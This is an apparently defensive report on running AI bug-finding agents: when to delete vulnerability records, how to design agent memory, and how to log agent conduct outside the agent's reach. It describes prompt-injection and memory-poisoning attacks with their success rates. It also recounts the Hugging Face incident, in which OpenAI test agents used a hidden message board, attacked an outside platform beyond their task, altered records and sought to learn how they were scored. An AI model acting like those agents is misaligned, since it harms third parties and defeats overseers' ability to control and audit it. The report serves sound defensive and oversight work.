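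The Mozilla thief got into Bugzilla, the bug tracker, with the password of someone who had access to its private security reports. That person had probably used the same password on another website that was breached, according to Mozilla's *Improving Security for Bugzilla* (2015). The thief had access from at least September 2014, and possibly from a year earlier, and opened 185 private entries. Of these, 53 described severe vulnerabilities, but Mozilla had already fixed 43 of those in the released version of Firefox by the time the thief read about them.

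The other ten were still open. Mozilla fixed two of them within 7 days of the thief's visit and five more within 36 days, while the last three took 131, 157 and 335 days. Mozilla (2015) believes that the thief used one of the flaws fixed within 36 days to collect private data from Firefox users visiting a news site in Russia. The company patched that flaw on 6 August 2015. The three slowest repairs accounted for more than three quarters of the total time the ten flaws stayed open, yet Mozilla found no sign that anyone had exploited them. A flaw that stays open longer gives attackers more opportunity, but they may need only a few days.

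Microsoft's case shows how hard it can be to tell whether a theft did any harm. Reuters' *BACK IN 2013* (2017) relies on five former employees, who said a skilled hacking group had reached the company's internal bug database in early 2013. The database described critical, unfixed flaws in products such as Windows and had little protection beyond a password. Microsoft did not tell its customers and declined to discuss the incident with Reuters.

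Microsoft compared the dates of later break-ins at other organisations with the dates on which flaws had entered its database and been patched. According to the former employees, attackers had used some of the same flaws, but Microsoft concluded that they could have learned of them elsewhere. This rediscovery argument helped Microsoft justify its silence, four years before the first large studies of rediscovery. Three of the five former employees said that the study had too little data for a firm conclusion. It relied on automatic crash reports, although sophisticated attacks seldom cause crashes and the most sensitive machines are the least likely to send such reports. Mozilla could say more about its own breach because Bugzilla's logs recorded which entries the thief had opened and when.

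A more recent theft, from the network equipment company F5, led to a similar dispute. In October 2025, F5 disclosed that a government-backed group had stolen source code for its BIG-IP products and information about vulnerabilities it had not yet made public. A week later, F5's *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* (2025) reported no evidence that anyone was exploiting those vulnerabilities or had leaked the files. By then, F5 had released updates for the serious flaws described in the stolen material.

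F5 first believed that one of the flaws it patched that October could only interrupt a service, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are exploiting RCE vulnerability in BIG-IP APM systems (CVE-2025-53521)* (2026). In March 2026, F5 learned that attackers could use the flaw to run their own code without logging in, and that some were doing so. F5 has not said when those attacks began.

Beazley Security (2026), the security arm of an insurer, concluded that the attackers "appear to have used the stolen data". That is plausible but unproven, because F5 had published the patch five months before it learned of the attacks, and someone could have worked out the flaw by comparing the old and new versions. Even so, the episode shows the risk of deleting only the records labelled severe. F5's staff had underrated this flaw, and a thief who also held the source code was in a good position to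 notice the mistake.

In September 2026 an attacker's AI agent broke into the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), a non-profit whose volunteers find and report vulnerabilities. The agent exploited two previously unknown flaws in Zammad, the institute's helpdesk software, and gained full control of that system within seconds. Help Net Security's *AI agent used Zammad zero-days to breach Dutch vulnerability disclosure non-profit* (2026) reports that the agent then read and copied data from other services. At the start of October, DIVD had not said which data the agent copied, but it may have included unpublished vulnerability reports.

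Such reports can stay sensitive for a long time. The public case list of DIVD CSIRT, the institute's response team, includes a case about charging stations that lasted 673 days and one about solar equipment that lasted 841. These durations suggest that the 60 days in the worked example would be short for some kinds of equipment, although they are not repair times, since a case may stay open after a repair.

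### Which records to delete first

The records stolen from Mozilla and Microsoft were in databases that their staff were using to fix the flaws, so neither company could have deleted an open entry without hindering the repair. An operator of bug-finding agents, however, has many copies that the repair doesn't need. None of these cases shows a thief taking an agent's transcripts or memory files, but the same details would be just as useful if stolen from there.

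Deletion protects most when the flaw is severe, hard to find and far from being fixed. If cheap models failed to find a flaw in the operator's own test, the operator should delete the spare copies of its location and reproducer first, including any image that triggers the crash in a scratch directory and any one-line note in persistent memory. Flaws in private code that outsiders cannot search should get the same priority, because a stolen record might be an outsider's only way to learn of the flaw.

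Exported lists deserve similar priority. A thief who gets a spreadsheet of every open finding, sorted by severity, is spared a long search through transcripts. People make these lists for meetings and progress reports, and they can export a new one from the findings database whenever they need it.

If nobody has reported a finding, no repair is coming, so t has no limit and the formula gives its maximum, 1/r, which is about 527 days for a half-life of one year. Deleting the only record would remove the risk of theft but leave the flaw in the software for someone else to find. If the finding is credible, the operator should first report it and then delete the spare copies.

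Deleting a record achieves little if cheap models can easily find the flaw in public code, since attackers can find it almost as quickly as they could read the record. It also achieves little if users have installed the fix or will have it within a few days. Of the 53 severe flaws that the thief read about in Mozilla's records, ten were still unfixed, and the other 43 were probably useless against Firefox users. Deletion is still useful when a patch exists but many users have not installed it, as the F5 attacks show.

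Deletion also does less against an intruder who stays in the network. Suppose an operator's agents produce the same number of findings every day. A thief who copies everything once gets 30 days of findings if the operator deletes records after 30 days, and 365 if it deletes them after a year, so the shorter period cuts the loss by 92 per cent. An intruder who stays for a year also reads each new finding as it arrives, and gets 395 days of findings under the 30-day limit instead of 730, a cut of only 46 per cent. The group that stole from F5 had been in its network for at least 12 months. To protect against such a group, an operator has to limit who can open the records while they exist. Mozilla did this after its breach by requiring two-factor authentication and reducing what each user could see.

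## What an agent should remember from one session to the next

An agent's software can load persistent memory into the next session automatically, whereas an intruder has to search for a database or a transcript. If the agent that found the palette bug leaves a note about it, a later session may read that note while working for a different client. The later session may also act on anything else that has got into the notes. Without notes, it repeats work that the operator has already paid for.

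### How bug-finding agents remember

The simplest memory is a text file. Claude Code loads a file named CLAUDE.md when a session starts, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, loads one named AGENTS.md. These files can point to other notes, which the agent opens only if it decides to (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, *Bad Memory*, 2026). Both people and agents write in the memory files.

An exploration trace records where an agent has already looked. ClearAgent (Xiang Chen and colleagues, ICFP/SPLASH 2025) searches compiled programs for vulnerabilities. According to the review by Nie and colleagues, it keeps a list, outside the model's context, of the functions and code blocks it has visited, and uses it to choose where to look next and to decide whether a suspected bug deserves validation. The review classes this as short-term memory, but an operator could save the trace so that a later session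 can resume the search.

Other agents have a store of past cases, and software retrieves the ones most like the current task. PropertyGPT, also in the review, checks smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. Its store holds rules that people wrote for earlier contracts, and it adapts a similar rule for each new contract.

Agents can also keep lessons from failed attempts. *RefPentester* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant for penetration testing, the practice of attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. After each step, a language model scores the result. Successful steps go into a success log, and failed steps go into a failure log with a suspected reason. The success log lasts until the test ends, and the failure log empties as soon as a step succeeds, although Nie and colleagues class this as long-term memory. An operator can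 therefore reduce repeated mistakes within a test without keeping anything afterwards.

Nie and colleagues found long-term memory in 57 of the 100 papers they examined, but that category includes reference collections that people had prepared in advance. Agents store new material of their own, such as reports or patches, in only seven papers.

An attacker would want the same details that help an agent resume its work. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026), a study of agents that develop exploits over long sessions, includes the prompt for retrieving earlier notes. The prompt requires the model to copy addresses, file paths, function names, crash output and code exactly, and to list the approaches that failed.

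### What memory gains

*AutoTrace* (Zibaeirad, Vieira and Zimmermann, 2026) is one of the few experiments that compare the same agent with and without memory. The agent receives a published fix and has to find the statement where the original flaw did its damage; it doesn't search for new vulnerabilities. During a run, it remembers which of its proposals automatic checks have rejected. Between cases, it keeps only general statistics, such as which dangerous operations to expect with a given type of flaw.

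The complete system reached the right function for all 25 known vulnerabilities. It reached 21 without the memory of rejected proposals and 23 without the statistics from earlier cases, though a difference of two cases could easily be chance. Removing the agent's ability to reflect and try again had a larger effect, reducing the total to 17. Zibaeirad and colleagues call the effects of the four components they tested roughly additive, but the separate losses add up to 68 percentage points, while removing all four together lowered the success rate by 40 points. The components' functions must partly overlap, so an agent that can already reflect on its mistakes may gain less from memory than the separate figures suggest.

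RefPentester offers weaker evidence. In three runs against one practice machine, it captured all six hidden credentials, while GPT-4o alone captured five. RefPentester also had a knowledge base and a step-by-step plan, and Dai and colleagues did not test its memory separately. More generally, *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) concludes that agents without reflection waste a substantial part of their budget repeating failed actions.

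Stored knowledge can also make an agent worse. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 penetration-testing systems on the same challenges and removed the knowledge bases from six of them. Three improved, one from 42 points to 57 and another from 83 to 90. In the logs, retrieved material often did not fit the target and led the agent to try the wrong kind of attack. These were prepared reference collections, but an agent that retrieves its own old cases could be misled in the same way. The knowledge bases helped reliably only when they contained tested reproducers for specific known vulnerabilities, which are also the most dangerous thing an operator could keep when a flaw has no fix.

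Preventing duplicates is a clearer benefit, and it doesn't require the agents to remember anything. Cloudflare gives each finding a stable key in a database outside the model, so a bug that is found again reopens its old record. Ordinary code picks out likely matches by comparing files, functions and rare words, and an agent then judges those matches. Cloudflare merged 5,442 of 13,841 findings (39 per cent) this way. The merging happens after a hunting agent files its finding, so that agent never needs to read the earlier ones.

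An agent searching for variants of a known flaw needs the details of that flaw. When Cloudflare's agents find a flaw in a shared component, another agent identifies the repositories that use the component and starts new searches there. This all happens within the same run, so the details don't have to go into notes that unrelated sessions will read.

Records of completed searches can do harm if they overstate what was ruled out. If a session misses a fault in a function it reads, as often happened in the Windows tests, and a memory file then lists that function as clean, later sessions will skip it. Cloudflare divides each repository into combinations of code area and attack type, and queues more searches wherever coverage looks thin. A note such as "searched once for memory errors", with the model and date, gives the next session enough information to plan its work and reveals very little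 to a thief.

### How findings cross between clients

An agent's memory can leak a vulnerability even without an attacker. Suppose a security firm's agent finds the palette bug while testing one client's product and records the faulty function in a shared notes file. The next week, the firm tests a competitor's product that uses the same image library. The agent reads the note, confirms the bug in minutes and includes it in the competitor's report. The competitor now knows about an unrepaired flaw in the first client's product, though nobody at the firm decided to disclose it.

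A later user could also ask the agent what it knows about the library. An instruction to keep the notes secret is weak protection, because the text is already in the model's context. Gadgil and colleagues cite an experiment in which attackers who adapted their methods got past 12 published defences against such manipulation more than 90 per cent of the time. Separate storage is much safer if the software selects one client's store before the session starts and the agent cannot open another.

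Separate memory stores do not help if several users share one. *Zombie Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a company agent that saves part of a malicious web page as a useful procedure. Days later, another employee opens an unrelated support ticket, and the saved text causes the agent to send parts of that ticket to an outside address. With a bug-finding agent, the stolen text could be a new finding that was never in memory.

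### Planted text in memory

Bug-finding agents read code, comments and documentation written by strangers, some of whom want the agents to miss vulnerabilities. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides text that the model mistakes for instructions. The effect normally ends with the session, but if the agent saves the text, that text can influence every later session that reads it.

Yang and colleagues tested this with agents based on Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash. The agents visited pages containing planted text during ordinary tasks and then received unrelated tasks. Agents that stored their raw history followed the attacker's instructions in about 77 per cent of the later tasks. The rate fell to about 12 per cent when the model saved a short reflection on each session, and to between 3 and 15 per cent when it saved refined lessons. Summarising removed much of the planted text as noise,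 but Yang and colleagues still reject it as a defence because any planted text that survives can become a permanent rule.

Gadgil and colleagues tested attacks in which the planted text was already in the notes files of Claude Code or Codex. The text was meant to make the agent expose a private key, install an outdated package with known flaws, or recommend a particular credit card. Across ten trials of each attack, the average success rate was 63 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5, 60 per cent for GPT-5.5, 30 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 23 per cent for GPT-5.2. The outdated package attack worked best because installing a package looks like routine setup. Three of the models installed it in 80 to 100 per cent of trials, while GPT-5.2 accepted the instruction but never ran the command.

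An agent can refuse to follow planted text and still leave it for the next session. When the researchers repeated each attack over several sessions, Opus 4.7 obeyed in 27 per cent of cases, yet the text was still in the files at the end of 97 per cent of the sequences. In the credit-card trials, it typically warned the user and offered to delete the rule. A weaker model that opens the same file later may obey the text. But in early trials the researchers could not easily make these agents overwrite their memory files with outside content, so getting the text into memory may be the harder part of the attack.

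In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) used documentation, such as a project's README, to plant false records of successful tasks in an agent's memory. The agent, a data-analysis assistant using GPT-4o, ran code from the document and so created a memory store that mixed genuine records with false ones. A few false records then made up a large share of what it retrieved for ordinary tasks. The attack depends on the agent running code it finds in documentation and not tracking where its memories come from. Bug-finding agents routinely run code from strangers' projects, so nothing inside their sandbox should be able to write to the memory store.

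An attacker would probably gain most by making the agent overlook a flaw. AutoTrace treats whoever wrote the code as a possible attacker. Memories can influence where its agent searches, but nearly every flaw it reports must also pass fixed checks that no model can override. Planted text would therefore be unlikely to produce a false report, but it could still steer the search away from a real flaw, which is enough to hide a back door.

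*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter safeguard for memory that many agents share. The main agent can read only text that the user has typed or approved. Everything else in memory appears as a label with hidden contents until a person or a checking model approves the exact text. In a test with planted memories, no attacks succeeded when a model did the checking. Once enough users have approved an entry, everyone can use it without another check.

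Up to 90 agents built a shared store under these rules, and none of the directly injected entries reached the approved tier. New agents with access to the store did significantly better on unfamiliar customer-service tasks. Jiang and colleagues did not test the method on bug finding. It would have a serious drawback there, because collecting approvals means showing an entry to several users, and as few people as possible should learn about an unfixed vulnerability.

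### Four memory policies

| Policy | What a later session receives | Main weakness | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | The code and the task | Agents repeat failed attempts and find the same bugs again | Short audits; very confidential code |
| One project only | Coverage, failed attempts and findings from the same project | Planted text can persist, and a thief gets specific details | A long search of one codebase for one client |
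| General lessons only | Common mistakes and useful methods, without names or locations | Lessons may be too vague, or may still identify a flaw | Many clients with similar kinds of code |
| Full shared memory | Everything from every project | One leak or planted entry can affect every project | One organisation's own code; flaws that users have already patched |

Keeping no memory between sessions is less of a drawback than it first appears. Separate runs find different bugs, so an operator has reason to repeat searches from a fresh start anyway, and software can merge duplicate findings afterwards. The policy suits a job that fits into one or two sessions. It wastes effort when agents spend hours building a test environment or learning how a large program works, because they must repeat that work each session. The operator must also make sure that agents have no unofficial place to leave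 notes, such as the unsanctioned message board that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents used during the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

An agent that remembers only its current project has most of what it needs for a long search. It can skip approaches that failed, return to unfinished areas and look for related bugs in the same code. Memories should be separated by who is entitled to the findings, which may not match how the code is divided into repositories. If two clients use the same open-source library, the agent needs a separate memory for each. When a job ends, the operator can delete that project's entire memory without sorting through it.

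General lessons suit an operator with many clients, because the agent can reuse what it learned without carrying one client's findings to another. The experiments offer some support for this. AutoTrace's memory between cases contained no locations and may have helped slightly, and in the *Zombie Agents* tests, summarised memories carried far less planted text than raw history did. The main difficulty is checking that a lesson is general.

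Full shared memory is reasonable when everyone who can start a session is already allowed to see every finding. A company that searches its own repositories comes closest to meeting this condition, and sharing is particularly useful there if a flaw in one repository exposes another through a dependency. Full sharing also requires strict control over who can write to the memory, since a single poisoned entry would reach every project. It is hard to justify for a firm with competing clients, however convenient it is.

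An operator can combine these policies. For most bug-finding work, a sensible starting point is a separate memory for each project, a small shared collection of reviewed lessons, and a findings database that hunting agents cannot read. After a fix reaches users, the operator can move the flaw's details into the shared collection to help agents search for variants.

### Turning a finding into a general lesson

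Suppose the agent that found the palette bug leaves this note, in which the file and function names are invented:

> load_palette in src/palette.c copies the declared number of colours into a 256-entry table without checking it. A picture declaring 300 colours crashes it.

The next agent can go directly to the flaw, and so can a thief. A first attempt at a rewrite might be "Image libraries often fail to check the size of a palette." This contains no file or function name, but someone who knows which image library the operator has been testing can find its palette code in minutes. A better version drops the subject matter as well:

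> When a file includes a count of its items, check that the code compares that count with the available space before copying the items.

This lesson applies to fonts, network messages and many other formats. The operator should also remove clues that let a reader work out where it came from, such as a folder with the library's name or a date that matches the test's.

The formula for extra days of knowledge roughly estimates how much each version would help a thief. With the repair 60 days away and a half-life of one year, as before, the original note would give the thief about 57 extra days.

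AutoTrace gives some indication of how much it helps to know only the type of flaw. Its agent found a verified answer in 59.5 per cent of cases when it had correctly predicted the type, and in 52.1 per cent when it had not. If the general lesson sped up the thief's search by the same ratio, the half-life would fall from 365 days to about 320, and the thief would gain about half a day. This is only an illustration, because AutoTrace starts from a known repair, and flaws whose type is easy to predict may also be easier to locate.

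The result changes if the thief can connect the lesson to the library. Suppose only a tenth of the library's code copies items from a file, so the thief can skip the rest and search ten times faster. The half-life falls to about 37 days, and the lesson is worth 21 extra days. Removing the function's name still helps, but more than a third of the original risk remains.

An operator can measure this by running 40 fresh sessions of its own agents, 20 with the rewritten lesson and 20 with an unrelated lesson of similar length. Each session gets the whole library and no hint about the file. The unrelated lesson serves as a control, because almost any advice might make an agent more careful. The sessions should run on the operator's own machines, for the same reason as in the earlier test with cheap models.

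A useful lesson will probably help agents find the palette bug, since it is meant to help with bugs of that kind. The operator therefore needs to test the lesson on a comparison flaw too, such as a similar one that another project's maintainer has already repaired. Suppose the lesson raises the number of successful sessions out of 20 from 2 to 5 for the comparison flaw, but from 2 to 14 for the palette bug. Then the lesson probably still contains something specific to the palette bug, and the operator should rewrite it again or hold it back until users have the repair. If the lesson helps with neither flaw, there is no reason to keep it.

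### Signs that a memory policy is failing

| Sign | Likely cause | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Details of one client's code appear in another client's session | The stores are not properly separate | Put a harmless invented finding in one store and search the other clients' transcripts for it |
| File paths, function names or crash output appear among the general lessons | Summaries are copying details from findings | Scan new entries automatically and have a person review the matches |
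| A notes file contains a line that nobody can explain | Planted text, or an edit that nobody recorded | Compare the file before and after each session, and record the source of every new entry |
| Agents keep repeating failed commands | The memory is too thin, or agents are not retrieving it | Count the repeated failures in each run |
| Agents find fewer bugs with memory than without | Old or unsuitable entries are misleading them | Run both versions on a repository with known flaws |
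| Sessions end quickly and find nothing | A tool has crashed, or an entry is steering agents away | Repeat the session with memory switched off |

Cloudflare already uses versions of the last two checks. It tests each prompt change on a repository set aside for this purpose and measures whether coverage improves. It also labels any hunting session with no findings as shallow and reruns it, because a suspiciously fast finish usually means something has crashed. An operator can test memory changes the same way Cloudflare tests prompt changes.

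Opus 4.7's refusals show that watching what agents do is not enough to detect planted text. Someone also has to inspect the files and read the warnings that agents leave in their replies. After finding a planted entry, an operator should check everything agents have written since it appeared, because deleting the entry may not be enough. In the private-key trials, Haiku 4.5 obeyed the planted rule in 60 per cent of first sessions and in every later session. The rate rose because the model had copied the harmful code into the project and then treated that code as an example.

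## What to log so that an agent's conduct can be reconstructed

An agent's memory files contain what the agent chose to write down, so they are poor evidence of what it did. Tool logs and transcripts are better evidence because the surrounding system produces them. Suppose that three weeks after an agent found the palette bug, a stranger uses it to attack people who have the image library installed. The operator will have to establish which agent handled the finding, exactly what it found, what it did and when, who told it to, and where the finding went afterwards.

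*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the evidence needed to reconstruct an agent's conduct into activity logs, information about the agent's tools, and documentation of the system, including a history of changes to it. An agent may behave differently because someone updated the model or the prompt, and investigators can establish this later only if each log entry identifies the version in use. The entry should also identify the safeguards in force. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the models were running with reduced safeguards, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

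### The records of the Hugging Face incident

While OpenAI was testing agents on hacking tasks, about 1,200 of them began to communicate through an improvised message board. About 700 of these later attacked Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days spent on OpenAI's premises working out what the agents had done. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

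The investigators had two main records. One was a copy of the message board with 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of about 5,900 files and about 63,000 of them separate messages. The other was a set of about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had other AI agents read them, using about $400,000 worth of model credits. These agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice.

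The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each agent but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not recover the missing times with the time and computing power available. The investigators looked for moments when an agent happened to see the time, for instance in a web server's reply, and spaced the actions between those moments evenly. If an agent saw 14:00 and then 14:10, with nine entries between them, they assigned the fifth entry 14:05.

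To test the method, the investigators hid known times one by one, about 139,000 in all, and estimated each from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds and 99.8 per cent of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. Known times tend to cluster, so the test is a weak guide to accuracy in long stretches without one. Errors of a few minutes hardly affect a general chronology, but they can reverse the order of two discoveries. The investigators could not be sure that three agents had used one technique before the agent that made it widely known. An operator could face the same problem in a dispute over who first knew of a vulnerability.

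To estimate how much was missing from the transcripts, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the action that produced each one. It found the action for 93 messages. For six more, it could tell which agent wrote the message but could not find the action, usually because the transcript ended too early or a reset had erased that part. It could not trace the last message to any agent.

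Wijk and colleagues concluded that they had transcripts from the agents responsible for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity, but that these transcripts contained only a little over 90 per cent of the activity itself. With 93 exact matches in a sample of 100, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 86 to 97 per cent. The method also detects missing activity only if that activity left a message on the board. Some agents used other channels, and an agent that did so could be missing from both the transcripts and the board.

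An earlier version of this check exposed a much larger gap. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts that its staff had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Tracing messages showed that this set held only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. OpenAI then searched for every agent in the tests that had used the board, which produced 1,196 transcripts. An operator that keeps only transcripts that look suspicious at the time would probably keep a similarly small share of the evidence.

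Resets caused some of the remaining gaps. Each agent worked in a container, a closed-off software environment. A reset returned the container to an earlier state and removed the latest part of the transcript. The investigators estimated that resets had erased the records of 3 to 4 per cent of what the agents did after finding the board. After one reset, an agent found its own messages on the board but had no record of sending them. Agents had also altered some of the records they could reach, and the investigators could not rule out changes they had missed.

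The investigators also struggled to establish who had acted and on whose instruction. Agents chose their own names on the board, and any agent could post under any name. One posted as another by accident. The investigators did not know at first whether a name always belonged to the same agent, and became confident that it did only once they had nearly all the transcripts. Agents also passed instructions to each other. Of 30 agents picked at random, nine had received work from a single coordinating agent, either directly or through other agents. The prompts from OpenAI's staff explain only part of what those nine did.

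Nobody could tell the investigators why a large share of the agents stopped at once, at about 01:30 on 12 July. On 13 July the agents gained administrator access to the system that hosted the board, but the investigators did not learn what the agents did with it, if anything. OpenAI copied the board a week later, so someone could have changed it in the meantime, although the investigators thought this unlikely. The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure, where ordinary logs of shutdowns and administrator actions might have settled all three questions.

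The victim, Hugging Face, also had records, and counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. A target's logs are a useful check on the operator's, but the operator cannot count on getting them.

### Recording from outside the agent's environment

An agent can change files inside its own container, and a reset can erase them. The recorder should therefore run somewhere the agent cannot write, at points that every action must pass through. These include the gateway that carries network traffic, the service that starts commands, and the server that relays prompts to the model provider. The recorder should log the actions it observes rather than rely on descriptions from the agent's environment.

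For DeepBinary, the Windows benchmark, Kim and colleagues had a program outside the agent's reach log every crash of the target machine, whether or not the agent reported it. The automated judge was also independent of the agent and accepted a crash only if its own debugger recorded it. Evidence the agent had saved could support a claim but not prove it.

An operator can compare crashes with reports to see what its agents left out. GPT-6 Sol crashed its targets 431 times and filed 138 reports, while Kimi K3 caused 129 crashes and filed 32. An agent may crash a machine many times while studying one bug, so the difference is not suspicious in itself. But an operator could check whether each unreported crash belongs to a known finding. A crash that doesn't may come from a vulnerability the agent overlooked or did not report, and the operator would not know to look for it without the outside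 recorder.

DeepBinary's record of which functions the agent had inspected was still incomplete in 12 of the 84 searches in the main comparison. For six reports, Kim and colleagues had to estimate how far into the search the agent had found the bug.

Every entry needs a sequence number and a time from a clock that the agent cannot set. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which gathered advice from 23 experts on reporting security incidents that involve agents, notes that clocks on different machines may disagree. Sequence numbers show the order of entries from one recorder, and a missing number reveals a lost entry. At 500 bytes an entry, a log of the 17,600 actions that Hugging Face counted would fill only about 9 megabytes.

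The recorder should store an entry before each action runs and add the result afterwards, so that the log still shows the action began if a reset interrupts it. Each reset should also have an entry with its time, its cause if known, and the last sequence number before it. Recording should continue until the machine stops, even if the agent's session has ended. In the Hugging Face case, a background process posted a message about three and a half hours after its agent's transcript broke off.

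The system, not the agent, should assign each agent's identity. When one agent gives work to another, the log entry should identify both agents and the original task, so an investigator can trace the work back to a person. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever runs the orchestration layer, the software that starts and coordinates agents, responsible for keeping these trails consistent. That works for planned delegation, but OpenAI's agents passed work through a channel no one had planned. Only a record of network traffic or of the shared system would capture those handoffs.

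Logs can also fail without interference. OpenAI once discovered that a fault had stopped it from publishing some audit-log entries, including changes to API keys and user accounts. It then added alerts for unexpected drops in the number of events of each type, and began storing some details in a second place. An operator can do the same, and can also test its log each month by picking 100 findings and outgoing connections at random and tracing each to a logged action. Even if it can trace all 100, up to about 3 per cent of such events could still be missing from the log.

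The operator should also log who reads the logs, including the searches they run and the files they export. Mozilla relied on such a record after its breach. The record should cover AI readers too, because in the Hugging Face inquiry they read far more of the transcripts than any person did. Someone other than the usual readers should control this access log. Each extract should carry the number of the entry it came from. After leaving OpenAI's premises, Wijk and colleagues could no longer tell which agent had produced one of the passages they quoted.

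### How a hash chain exposes later changes

A recorder outside the container protects the log from the agent, but an administrator, or an intruder with an administrator's password, could still edit it. A hash chain makes such edits visible. It uses a hash function, such as SHA-256, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. If one character of the text changes, so does the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to produce a different text with the same one. In a chain, each fingerprint covers the previous fingerprint as well as the new entry:

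fingerprint n = hash(fingerprint n − 1, n, entry n)

Here is a log with three entries. The fingerprints are invented and shortened to four characters, whereas real SHA-256 fingerprints are usually written with 64.

| Number | Entry | Previous fingerprint | New fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 June, 10:02: user 31 starts agent 7 on project 4 | 0000 | a41c |
| 2 | 3 June, 10:41: agent 7 files finding 12 | a41c | 09be |
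| 3 | 20 July, 09:15: user 31 sends finding 12 to the maintainer | 09be | e7d2 |

Suppose user 31 later changes the date in entry 2 to 18 July, to hide a delay of nearly seven weeks. An auditor recalculates the chain from the beginning. Entry 1 still gives a41c, but entry 2 now gives 51f0 instead of 09be, so the check fails there. If the user also replaces 09be with 51f0, the check fails at entry 3, because e7d2 depends on the old value. The auditor would also notice if the user deleted entry 2, because the entry numbers would jump from 1 to 3.

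Someone who can rewrite the whole log can get around this by recalculating every later fingerprint. The chain is then consistent but ends in, say, c83a, and only a copy of e7d2 kept somewhere else would reveal the change. The same is true if the user removes entry 3, which leaves a valid chain of two entries. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, therefore lets the operator copy the latest fingerprint to outside storage that accepts no changes. Entries added since the last copy can still be changed without detection, so an operator that copies the fingerprint every minute leaves about a minute's entries at risk.

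An append-only log goes further, because it allows new entries but prevents edits and deletions. However, *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that if the operator administers the log itself, outsiders must trust the operator that the log is intact. It lists alternatives, including independent timestamping services and public transparency logs. The operator can send these only the fingerprint and keep the entries private.

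A hash chain cannot detect an entry that was false when the recorder wrote it, or an action that nobody logged. If entry 3 had named the maintainer when the finding went to someone else, all the fingerprints would still match. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with 28 omissions and false entries in a log kept by the agent's own harness, the software that runs the agent. A hash chain over that log detected none of them, while a log kept outside the harness exposed all 28. The experiment was small, but any correct chain would have failed because the entries it protected were already wrong. An operator with time for only one improvement should therefore move the recorder outside the harness and add the chain later.

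The same paper shows that logs can prove misconduct more easily than good conduct. One authentic entry can prove that an agent did something forbidden, provided there is a complete record of what it was allowed to do. To show that the agent did nothing forbidden, the operator needs independent records that would have captured any violation. In the palette case, the operator could prove that a particular user exported the finding, but it could prove that the finding never leaked from its systems only if it had logged every route out.

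### Which fields accountability needs

A serious objection to keeping complete transcripts is that they contain details of unrepaired flaws. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend recording all messages, reasoning, tool arguments and tool responses, but warn that such logs can expose confidential information. Only some of this material is sensitive for most agents, but a bug-finding agent's purpose is to produce sensitive information. An operator that logs everything therefore creates a second database of findings, which it may not protect as carefully as the first.

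The EU AI Act requires logs for high-risk AI systems and says they must be kept for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and that the Act does not specify which fields to log for tool calls, memory or delegation. According to *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), the Act also does not require cryptographic protection against tampering.

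The objection is much weaker against a short action log, which can contain enough information to answer most questions about the agent's conduct without describing the flaw. The operator can keep the transcript separately, under stricter rules.

| Question | Fields for the action log | Details to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent? | Agent and session numbers assigned by the system; versions of the model, prompt and tools; safeguards in force | Names that agents choose for themselves |
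| What did it do? | Type of action; the project or machine it affected; whether it succeeded; a fingerprint of the full record | Commands, output, file contents and reasoning |
| When? | Start and end times; sequence number; resets | Nothing |
| On whose instruction? | The person or agent that gave the task, and the chain back to a person; the permission used | The text of the prompt; passwords and access tokens |
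| What did it find? | Finding number; time of filing; current status | Location, explanation, reproducer and proposed repair |
| Where did the finding go? | Sender, recipient, channel and time; memory files that received it | The report itself |
| Who has read the records? | Reader, entry opened, time, reason and any export | The text that the reader saw |

Pustozerova and colleagues list authentication tokens among the elements to record, because they show whose permissions an agent used. The action log needs only an identifier for each token. A copy of a working token would give anyone who stole the log access to whatever the agent could reach.

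Even a log without technical details can reveal a flaw's location. If the log records every file an agent opens, and the agent opens the same file 40 times in the hour before it reports a finding, someone who steals the log would know where to look. An auditor usually needs only the repository or machine to check that the agent stayed within its permitted targets, so file names should go in the transcript instead of the log. The log will still show which projects have open findings, so the operator should restrict access to it.

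Some questions require the transcript. Wijk and colleagues learned from the agents' reasoning that agents often described the attack on Hugging Face as outside their task, and that most of them hoped to learn how the test was scored. An action log would have shown the break-in but neither of those facts. Ezell and colleagues caution that written reasoning does not always match the process that led to a model's action. Still, an operator that kept no transcripts would have much less evidence to use when deciding how to prevent a repeat.

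A reasonable arrangement is for the recorder to encrypt the transcript with a public key, which can encrypt a file but not decrypt it. Two people outside the bug-finding team each hold part of the private key needed to decrypt the transcript, and every decryption creates an entry in the access log. The action log contains the transcript's hash rather than its text, so the operator can later delete the transcript without breaking the hash chain.

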